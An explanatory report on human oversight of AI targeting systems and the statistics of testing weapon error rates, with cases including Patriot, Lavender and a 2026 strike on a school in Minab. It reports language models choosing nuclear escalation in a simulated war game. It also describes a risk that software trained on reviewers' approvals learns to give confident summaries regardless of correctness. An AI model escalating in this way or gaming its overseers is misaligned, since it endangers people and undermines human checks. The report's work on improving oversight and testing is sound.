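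Payne's simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. An opponent in a real conflict would similarly see a wrongful engagement but not the error behind it. In two games an accident led to all-out nuclear war, though GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme nuclear threats or attacks in both. No humans played the same games for comparison, and every game produced a winner, which may have encouraged aggression. The models also played national leaders over many turns, which is very different from controlling a drone that reacts within seconds.

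Most of the available remedies are rules for using the weapons. A commander can limit automatic return fire to the weapon that fired first, or require human approval before a machine attacks a new type of target. Each rule slows the response somewhat, and a side that fears losing the first exchange will be tempted to drop it. Testers could measure how much the rules help by running two targeting systems against each other in simulation, inserting one misidentification, and counting how many shots follow before a human could intervene.

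## How many of the machine's errors do human supervisors catch?

No armed force appears to have published how many wrong targets its reviewers catch. Experiments suggest that the proportion of errors people catch varies widely. In one, future US Army officers followed an AI system's wrong advice about 8% of the time on an easy task. In another, very experienced radiologists gave wrong answers more than half the time when shown a wrong answer from a supposed AI product. To catch errors, supervisors need time to check, information that did not come from the machine, the skill to recognise a mistake and the authority to refuse, all of which they can lose in a fast air campaign.

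### What a supervisor needs, and how it goes missing

Time for checking is usually the first thing to be cut, because armed forces buy targeting software to save time. Before 2026, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). Many of the 2,000 presumably did work other than checking targets, but a small staff has fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, one reviewer can check 24 targets in an eight-hour shift, and a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets a day needs 42 reviewers. With only ten, each target gets less than five minutes.

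The reviewer also needs independent evidence. Someone who sees only the software's summary and the database behind it can check only whether the software read the database correctly. If the database lists a school as a barracks, that check will confirm the mistake. A recent satellite image or a call to someone who has watched the building could expose it.

People stay good at recognising targets by practising, and automation takes away that practice. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her point to modern AI in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They worry most about newcomers, who may never learn to do the task well enough to judge the machine's work.

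A reviewer may have the formal authority to refuse an attack and still have reasons not to use it. A refusal delays the attack, and the reviewer may have to explain it to a superior, but has to explain an approval only if something goes wrong. If commanders judge a targeting team by how many targets it produces, every refusal counts against the team.

### An example with numbers

The table uses invented numbers for a system that proposes 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 60% of the wrong targets and lets 20 through, while a hurried reviewer rejects 10% and lets 45 through. The careful reviewer also mistakenly rejects 10% of valid targets, and the hurried one 2%. A third, inattentive reviewer rejects 60% of all targets at random.

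| | Wrong targets attacked | Valid targets attacked | Share of attacks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| Careful reviewer | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |
| Hurried reviewer | 45 | 931 | 4.6% |
| Random reviewer | 20 | 380 | 5.0% |

The random reviewer stops as many wrongful attacks as the careful one, but only by stopping most of the valid attacks too. A catch rate therefore means little unless testers also report how many valid targets the reviewer rejects. The careful reviewer rejects 95 valid targets while preventing 30 wrongful attacks, or about three valid targets for each wrongful attack prevented. If a rejected target only goes back for another look, the rejection mostly causes delay. But a missile launcher that drives away in the meantime may kill people later, so commanders can have good reason to complain about a reviewer who rejects too many targets.

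The fair comparison is between the machine alone and the machine with the reviewers it would really have, who would not catch all 50 errors. If a new version made only 30 errors in 1,000, it would cause fewer wrongful attacks on its own than the old version with a hurried reviewer, but more than the old version with a careful one. If the careful reviewer also checked the new version and still caught 60% of its errors, only 12 wrong targets would get through.

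The catch rate might not stay at 60%. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If the reviewer relaxed and caught only 10% of the new version's errors, 27 would get through. Testers therefore have to measure each new version together with its reviewers.

### What the experiments found

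*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how 135 people decided whether to kill in a simulated drone war. Participants saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, with each image marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark. Participants said how it had been marked, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot agreed or disagreed at random.

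When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67% of the time and accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. The robot had told them it could make mistakes. When it agreed, people became about 16 percentage points more confident in their answer, although its agreement carried no information.

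These participants were not soldiers, and the task did not resemble real targeting. The researchers designed it to leave people unsure, and they could not look at the marked image again. Deferring to the robot was also somewhat reasonable, because participants in the second experiment rated its ability well above their own, and if they had been right, following it would have made them more accurate. The experiment is best read as a warning about reviewers who have nothing to check the machine's answer against.

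Even experienced people who can examine the evidence themselves can still miss a machine's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell further, from 80% to 20%.

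*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment with a military theme, which measured how often people changed their answers after receiving advice rather than how many errors they caught. It gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. Participants then received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and changed their answer 23% of the time.

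A little knowledge of AI seemed to make people more willing to follow it. After allowing for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI switched on its advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice were also less likely to switch. Because a switch could correct a mistake as well as cause one, these figures don't measure the share of errors people catch.

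Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They measured automation bias in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%.

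The cadets also paid more attention than civilians did to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described it as extensively tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing, while civilians barely distinguished between the two. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible if the description is true, but officers who do this would check a system less if a contractor or commander oversold it.

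Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. But the number of trials counted roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% probably includes many in which the person already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how many valid targets an officer would refuse.

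The cadets' result is encouraging, but cadets are not yet officers, most finished the survey in about 12 minutes, and nobody was tired or in danger. The experiment tested only whether people act on bad advice, not whether they notice a problem when the machine gives no warning, which is most of the job for a human on the loop.

A longer study supports the same conclusion but relies on self-reports. *Robots in the moral loop* followed 62 military cadets for three months as they discussed ethical decisions with a robot or human adviser. None of the cadets with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and several said they did not trust a computer's morals. People often misjudge their own biases, so these reports are weaker evidence than a count of how often the cadets accepted wrong advice.

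### How oversight wears away

A supervisor who does well in a 12-minute survey may do worse after months in the job. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this happens to people who oversee AI agents. The agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, a problem developers call approval fatigue. It also produces plans and records faster than anyone can read them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as treating a fluent explanation as a sign that the work is correct. Since most requests are harmless, the shortcuts seem to work. By the time a dangerous request arrives, the user has lost track of what the agent is doing and may no longer have the skill to evaluate the request.

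Training software on its reviewers' approvals can lead them to catch fewer errors. A tired reviewer accepts a short, confident summary more quickly than one full of doubts. If the developer trains the next version to treat each acceptance as a success, the software will produce more confident summaries whether or not they are right. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk but have not measured it. A targeting system trained on officers' past approvals could develop the same fault, and its approval rate would rise as the officers' checking got worse.

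Their paper is a position paper that draws mainly on studies of coding, medicine and other civilian work. The evidence on fatigue in military tasks is mixed. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment in which people looked for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve their performance when they were alert. As they tired, their detection with the software did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A commander who relies on a tired operator's confidence could be badly misled.

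### Patriot and Lavender

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faults in automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews had been trained to rely on the machine in the situation where it failed, so an alert operator would have had to go against procedure as well as distrust the display.

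People can also cause a disaster by rejecting a machine's correct output. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A reviewer who can only veto the machine's proposals could not make this mistake, but one who can also order attacks that the machine did not propose may add errors.

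Accounts differ on how much officers checked the output of Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported, citing six intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, often only confirming that the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must examine each target independently.

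Kahn and colleagues consider the account that reviewers made decisions in seconds "likely incorrect". Relying on later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. No public audit has established which account is correct. If Kahn and colleagues are right, slower and more attentive reviewers would not have changed much, because they would have approved the same uncertain targets if they followed the rules. To prevent those approvals, commanders would have had to raise the standard of evidence.

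### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. Bloomberg counted at least 123 dead children, while Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. American officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons in the campaign, as Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

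The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The closest thing to an official account is a preliminary finding, which people briefed on the military's investigation described to the New York Times (2026) in March. They said investigators had found that the United States was responsible and that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. Investigators submitted a report in April, but an official told CNN that the military needed to look further because the failures went back years, according to a story in Egypt Independent.

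Everything else comes from unnamed sources or from people summarising them:

- An analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the note in a tool with no connection to the targeting database. Staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. Senators repeated these press reports in a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).
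- Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings in the targeting software to check old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such specialist reviewed the site. Some staff expected Maven to flag the outdated intelligence, and it did not. These details come from a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarises in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration.

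The headline of that article overstates its contents. Bloomberg's sources listed reliance on AI as one cause among several, and the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. The reports also differ on whether the software gave a warning. Both may be right if Maven displayed general reminders about old intelligence but no specific warning about the school.

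Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is "not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to Erfan, the company later added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that software could have provided a check that was missing, though it does not show that Palantir caused the strike.

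Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, but its role is also unclear. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while the New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets. In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, but that he said a human makes the final decision.

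If the reports are accurate, that human had little chance of catching the error. Semafor notes that reviewers with only outdated information who did not compare old and new satellite pictures would have had little reason to doubt the target. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many teams worked in parallel and had probably prepared some targets in advance, so that average is not a measure of how long anyone spent reviewing the school. Even a patient reviewer who checked only the database would have approved the target.

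Minab is weak evidence of automation bias in the narrow sense, because an officer working from the same database without AI might well have chosen the same building. It is much better evidence that a human in the loop adds little protection when the human and the software rely on the same mistaken record.

### Repair the oversight, or rely on it less?

Some people conclude from these failures that armed forces should repair human oversight. Ordinary fixes, such as connecting the analyst's notes to the targeting database and restoring the staff who look for civilians, would address much of what reportedly went wrong at Minab. The West Point results also suggest that training helps, though the experiment did not isolate its effect.

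Others conclude that armed forces should rely less on human oversight, because no training will let a person study a missile that arrives in seconds, or stay alert through thousands of correct proposals while waiting for a wrong one. The experienced radiologists had years of training and still followed bad suggestions. Some people who accept this argument would restrict what the machine may attack, while others would let it attack without approval.

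Weak oversight alone does not justify removing the human. In the example above, the hurried reviewer still prevented five wrongful attacks, but also blocked 19 valid ones. A weak reviewer becomes dangerous when a commander overestimates how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose the commander believes that reviewers catch 60% of errors and therefore accepts a cheaper system that makes 100 errors in 1,000 instead of 50. If reviewers really catch 10%, 90 wrongful attacks go ahead, compared with 50 from the better system with no reviewer.

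The evidence favours fixing human oversight wherever there is time for a real check. Where there isn't time, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles, commanders should assume that the supervisor will catch very few errors, and rely for safety on limits to what the weapon can attack and where. Neither conclusion shows that a machine should choose human targets by itself. The machine would at least have to make fewer mistakes alone than with well-supported reviewers, and nobody appears to have published that comparison. Human approval may also matter for legal responsibility, whatever the error rates.

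### How to improve supervision

Mitchell and colleagues collect many ways to help supervisors, and most would suit a targeting team. The evidence for them comes largely from civilian work, so an armed force would need to test them on its own staff.

- **Decide first.** The reviewer records a judgement before seeing the machine's. This makes the reviewer less likely to anchor on its answer, but it is not enough alone. Holbrook's participants decided first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed.
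- **Forced delay.** The software does not accept an approval until the reviewer has spent a set time on the evidence. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment in which measures that made people stop and think reduced overtrust in AI advice, though the task was planning healthy meals.
- **Independent evidence.** The reviewer must consult a recent source that the machine did not use, such as a new satellite picture. If the intelligence is too old, the software should block the strike, since people can ignore a warning. This is the measure most likely to have helped at Minab.
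- **Workload limits.** Commanders cap the number of targets per shift, enforce breaks and rotate staff. They also have reviewers identify some targets without AI, so that they keep the skill.
- **Freedom to refuse.** The reviewer does not report to the officer who wants the strike, and nobody rewards the team for the number of approvals.
- **Warnings about errors.** *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026) tested this with people classifying tissue samples. As the title indicates, warnings reduced the tendency to pick up the AI's mistakes and repeat them later without it.

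Commanders can also watch for approvals that get faster while the cases get harder. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that the software records reading time can leave the file open without reading it.

Planted errors are harder to game. The system occasionally proposes a target that its managers know to be wrong, and they record whether the reviewer rejects it. Airport security staff are tested in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. A military version would need a reliable way to stop anyone from striking the planted target. Managers would also have to include subtle errors, such as a school that an old database lists as a naval base, because reviewers could score well on obvious errors and still miss these. They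 should record rejections of valid targets too, so that nobody can pass by rejecting everything.

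## How much testing would show that errors are rare enough?

About 3,000 trials without an error would show, with 95% confidence, that a weapon errs less than once in 1,000 trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 error-free trials. Testers could run that many, at least on recorded images. But the result holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the war in which the weapon will be used, which is much harder to arrange than running enough trials.

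### Which errors to count

A developer's claim that its software is "99% accurate" gives a buyer little idea of how many attacks would be wrongful. Suppose a drone surveys 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are lawful targets, and its software classifies both targets and non-targets correctly 99% of the time. It flags 99 of the 100 targets, but also 1% of the other 9,900 vehicles, which is another 99. If the drone attacks everything it flags, half of its attacks are wrongful.

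Statisticians call the share of targets among all the objects the base rate. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the share of targets that the software flags, and *f* the share of other objects that it flags by mistake. Then

share of attacks that are wrongful = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*]

The same software would make a smaller share of wrongful attacks where targets are more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were targets, about 8% of its attacks would be wrongful. A stricter threshold also lowers the share, but the drone then misses more targets. If the software flagged only 80 of the original 100 targets and one in 1,000 of the other vehicles, about 11% of its attacks would be wrongful. To reach 1% while still flagging 99 targets, it could wrongly flag only one of the 9,900 other vehicles.

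Patriot batteries had a base-rate problem of this kind in 2003, when they shot down two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported that they engaged nine enemy missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. It put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. It added that up to 60 batteries were scanning the sky and could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone.

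The two losses amount to about one for every 20,000 sorties. They also make up 18% of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units that Hawley (2007) counted in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army Research Laboratory report. The error rate depends on whether it is calculated per sortie or per engagement, so a test report should give the number of wrongful engagements, the number of attacks, the number of objects the weapon assessed and the number of targets it missed.

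Testers also have to follow each trial through to the attack, because a weapon that labels everything correctly may still strike too close to civilians. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's parts may not reflect how well it performs in operations.

### How many trials without an error?

Suppose a weapon has a probability *p* of making an error in any one trial. Its chance of getting one trial right is 1 − *p*, and its chance of getting *n* independent trials right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers want that chance to be small, so that a weapon with an unacceptable error rate rarely passes by luck. If they want confidence *C*, they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 1 − *C*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

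*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

For 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the number of error-free trials needed, *n*, is roughly 3 divided by *p*. One error during the test raises the requirement by more than half, because the testers then have to rule out the possibility that a weapon with a higher error rate made only one error by luck.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
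|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |

Testers have to choose one column before they start. Suppose they plan for 2,995 trials without an error, see one error, and extend the test to 4,742 trials. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 trials then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. That probability rises further if they keep extending the test after each error.

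At a 95% confidence level, a weapon with exactly the unacceptable error rate would pass the test only 5% of the time. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that a weapon that passes is good enough. If most of the weapons that developers submit are bad, a large share of those that pass could still be bad.

A weapon that meets a standard of one error in 1,000 trials can still fail a test that requires 2,995 trials without an error. A weapon that errs once in 10,000 trials, ten times better than the standard, would fail 26% of the time, and one twice as good as the standard would fail 78% of the time. Developers therefore have reason to ask for a longer test that allows a few errors, which gives a good weapon a better chance of passing without making it easier for a bad one to pass.

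Software can process this many recorded images in hours once people have labelled them. Live trials are much slower. A range that ran 50 a day would need 60 days for 2,995 trials and about 600 days for 29,956.

Large fleets need even lower error rates. If 1,000 drones each assess 1,000 civilian vehicles a day, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means 100 wrongful attacks a day, assuming the drones carry enough weapons. Keeping the expected number to one a day would require an error rate of 1 in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take about three million trials without an error.

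### Comparing the weapon with people

Instead of a fixed error rate, officials could require the weapon to make fewer errors than the people it would replace. This may be easier to defend in public, but testers then have to measure both groups. Suppose human reviewers err in 2% of cases and the machine in 1%. The usual formula for the number of trials in each group is

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

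Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size if it exists. The formula gives about 2,300 trials for the machine and another 2,300 for the humans.

Testing human reviewers takes longer than testing the machine. At 20 minutes each, 2,300 human reviews take nearly 770 hours, or 96 eight-hour shifts. Testers would also need many different reviewers, because 2,300 decisions by three officers would mostly reflect how those three perform.

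Smaller differences require many more trials. Telling a 1% error rate from 1.5% takes about 7,700 trials in each group, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. If the machine is exactly as good as the humans, no number of trials will show that it is better. Officials could instead test whether it is at most slightly worse, but they would have to decide how many additional wrongful attacks to accept.

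The choice of human reviewers to compare the machine with matters as much as their number. Testers should use the best-supported reviewers the armed forces could provide, not tired and hurried ones.

### When the trials do not resemble the war

All these formulas assume that the trials are independent, that each has the same chance of error, and that the mix of situations in testing matches the mix the weapon will meet in service. Reliability engineers call the mix in service the operational profile.

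Test results may not be independent even when the data set looks ordinary. Suppose testers score 3,000 video frames from 60 passes over vehicles, and the software gets every frame right. If the software tends to be right or wrong for a whole pass, because the light and angle barely change, the testers have in effect run only 60 independent trials. Sixty trials without an error show that the error rate is below about 1 in 20, but the testers may believe they have shown it is below 1 in 1,000.

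*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes further problems with testing AI agents. An agent's first choice of source or tool affects every later step, so a small variation can lead to a different result. An agent that keeps a memory can also change from one week to the next without a software update, so trials run on different days may in effect test different systems. Richard and colleagues based this on a review of 240 testing practices and on how agents work, and did not run tests themselves. They think testers can still support narrow claims, such as one about a mission with firm boundaries, but not a broad claim that the whole system is safe.

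Rare situations may never appear in a random test. If one vehicle in 5,000 is a type of harvester that the software always mistakes for a missile launcher, 2,995 random trials have a 55% chance of including none of these harvesters.

An adapting enemy breaks the assumptions more completely, because the chance of error then depends on which tricks the enemy has discovered, and prewar trials cannot measure that. Their results still help judge how the weapon responds to undisguised vehicles.

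Test results for one software version may not apply to the next. In 2013 the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found that a new version of the Patriot software had improved against some threats and got worse against others. If developers retrain a drone's software every month, a range that needs 60 days for 2,995 live trials can't finish testing one version before the next replaces it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that self-driving cars need some road testing for each software version, because a general trend of improvement does not show that the latest version is safer.

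### The limits that engineers found in aircraft and cars

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, shows the limits of statistical testing for systems such as flight controls. If the software may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, a single copy that just meets this standard would run for an average of more than a million years before its first failure. Even 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and a good estimate needs several.

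Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In data from one experimental program, the projection reached the required reliability only after 23 fixes, and finding the 23rd fault would have taken about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are unrelated, they will fail together only once in a million uses, and engineers can show this by testing each version a few thousand times. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, two or more of 27 separately written versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated.

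The same problem affects a weapon that fires only when two recognition programs agree. Suppose each program mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about one lorry in 10,000. But if the second program is also wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong, both will be wrong about one lorry in 200. Testers therefore have to test the pair together rather than multiply the separate error rates.

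A weapon's targeting software probably doesn't need aircraft-level reliability, so Butler and Finelli's result doesn't rule out useful tests. They treat moderate failure rates, down to about one in ten million per hour, as a separate and less hopeless case. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), a paper from Britain's defence laboratory, shows that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* finds that science can justify only relatively modest claims. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is modest enough to justify, but one in a million for a whole fleet is much harder, and both require conditions to stay fixed.

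Road deaths are also too rare for testing to measure easily. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock used the same zero-error formula to calculate how much driving it would take to show that self-driving cars were at least this safe. They assumed a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

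| What testers want to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million miles (2 months) |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles (400 years) | 125 million miles (5.7 years) |
| The rate is 20% better than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles (500 years) | 161 million miles (7.3 years) |

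Traffic injuries are about 70 times as common as traffic deaths, so researchers can measure the injury rate with far less driving. Weapon testers can similarly measure less serious errors, such as when the software chose a wrong target but a human or a safety monitor stopped the attack. They would also have to show that a weapon with fewer of these near misses makes fewer wrongful attacks.

Kalra and Paddock called their own estimates optimistic because they treated the death rate for human drivers as exactly known. But drivers leave many crashes unreported, and that rate had fallen from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles in 19 years. A standard based on human performance with weapons would be even less certain, since armed forces appear to publish no comparable figures.

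### Can simulation supply the missing trials?

A simulator can run far more trials than a test range, in any weather and without endangering anyone. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends extensive simulation. It also warns that if testers cannot inspect a system's inner workings, its performance in untested scenarios will be unknown.

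A simulator can be wrong, and more runs will not correct it. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) divide the gap between a simulated and a real estimate into three parts. Two are chance variation in the simulated sample and in the real one, which both shrink as the samples grow. The third is the simulator's bias, which stays the same until someone builds a better simulator.

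They give an invented example of how to check a simulator for a self-driving car:

1. The testers drive 500 real scenarios and record 17 near misses, a rate of 3.4%.
2. They run 2,000 similar scenarios in the simulator and get 45 near misses, or 2.25%.
3. They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but get only 83%.
4. They double the simulated runs to 4,000. Confidence rises to 91%, which is still too low.
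5. They improve the simulator. It now gives 58 near misses in 2,000 runs, or 2.9%, and just passes.
6. They run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and estimate a rate between 2.69% and 2.98%.

The narrow final range describes only the simulator. The 500 real scenarios alone are consistent with a true rate from about 1.8% to 5%. Zhao and colleagues caution that testers still need other evidence that the simulator matches reality, such as the quality of its physical models.

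The method is even less helpful for rare errors. A tolerance of two percentage points is too coarse for a weapon that must err less than 0.1% of the time. If the weapon's true error rate is 0.1%, 500 real trials have a 61% chance of containing no errors, so testers would have few or no real errors to compare with the simulated ones. Validating the simulator at that level would take thousands of the real trials it was supposed to replace.

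Recognition software makes the problem worse because it may react to details that a person would not notice. In the Navy and Air Force experiment, radar classifiers trained on almost perfect simulated images did little better than chance on real ones. A simulator that looks convincing to officers may therefore give the wrong error rate.

Simulation is most useful for finding failures and for checking behaviour that depends less on realistic images, such as whether a drone stops at a boundary. Testers can reproduce the worst simulated failures on a test range. A hazard that the simulator leaves out can kill people, so it is a more serious problem than a failure that happens only in the simulator and wastes some time.

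### Searching for failures deliberately

Testers can also spend more of their trials on difficult cases, such as vehicles half hidden under trees. Suppose these make up 2% of what a drone will encounter. Testers run 1,000 easy trials and see one error, then run 1,000 hard ones and see 50. Simply adding the results gives an error rate of 2.6%, which is far too high because half of the trials were hard. Weighting each group by how common it is in service gives

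0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% ≈ 0.2%

If the drone moves to a region where 30% of vehicles are half hidden, the same results imply an error rate of about 1.6%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes this kind of reweighting for AI systems. Reweighting lets testers reuse old trials when conditions change, provided that the software behaves the same way within each group and that they know how common each situation will be, which in wartime they often have to guess.

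Testing hard cases is not always the best use of trials. Zhao and colleagues show that when all the failures occur in one type of situation, random trials find them sooner than testing every type equally, unless that type is rare in real use. They also cite an old study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many such faults may barely improve safety.

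That argument is weaker in war. A car's rare faults stay rare because nobody is trying to trigger them, but an enemy who finds a weapon's rare fault can trigger it repeatedly. Weapon testers therefore have more reason than car testers to look for unusual failures.

Adversarial testing by a red team can reveal weaknesses. If the team finds none, the weapon may be robust, or the team may have lacked time, skill or imagination. A success rate, such as 30 successful decoys out of 100, does not give the error rate in battle, because nobody knows how often the enemy will use that decoy. The test report should state how long the team had, what it knew about the software and what resources each successful trick required, so that officials can judge whether an enemy could do the same.

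Testers have to keep some of their test cases secret from the developer, who could otherwise train the software to pass them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires an independent set of test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. A secret set loses its value if developers learn which cases their software failed, so testers have to keep adding new ones. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error, so it sets no procedure for the operational testing of a general model such as Claude. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures mature.

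### How much can earlier evidence count?

Developers usually have some evidence about their system before a test begins, which may come from an earlier version, the same software on another drone, or years of civilian use. Bayesian statistics lets testers combine this evidence with results from new trials, which can reduce the number of new trials they need.

Suppose a weapon's error rate is either 1 in 10,000 trials, which is acceptable, or 1 in 500, which is not, and it completes 1,000 trials without an error. An acceptable weapon would do this about 90% of the time and an unacceptable one about 14%. How confident officials should now be that the weapon is acceptable also depends on how likely they thought that was before the trials.

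| Chance that the weapon is acceptable, before the test | After 1,000 trials without an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 90% | 98% |

A developer who was 90% confident before the test that the weapon is acceptable will be nearly certain afterwards, while a sceptic who started at 10% will still think it is probably unacceptable. Both have calculated correctly, but they disagree about whether the earlier evidence applies to this weapon.

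In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineering mailing list, a researcher reports reworking Kalra and Paddock's calculation in this way. The researcher considered this approach more realistic, because nobody would build a car without many precautions, but still found strong claims hard to prove. They said that confidence after a period of safe driving depended heavily on what people could justify believing beforehand. Zhao and colleagues describe a cautious version of the method, in which testers state only a few beliefs that they can defend and assume the worst about everything else.

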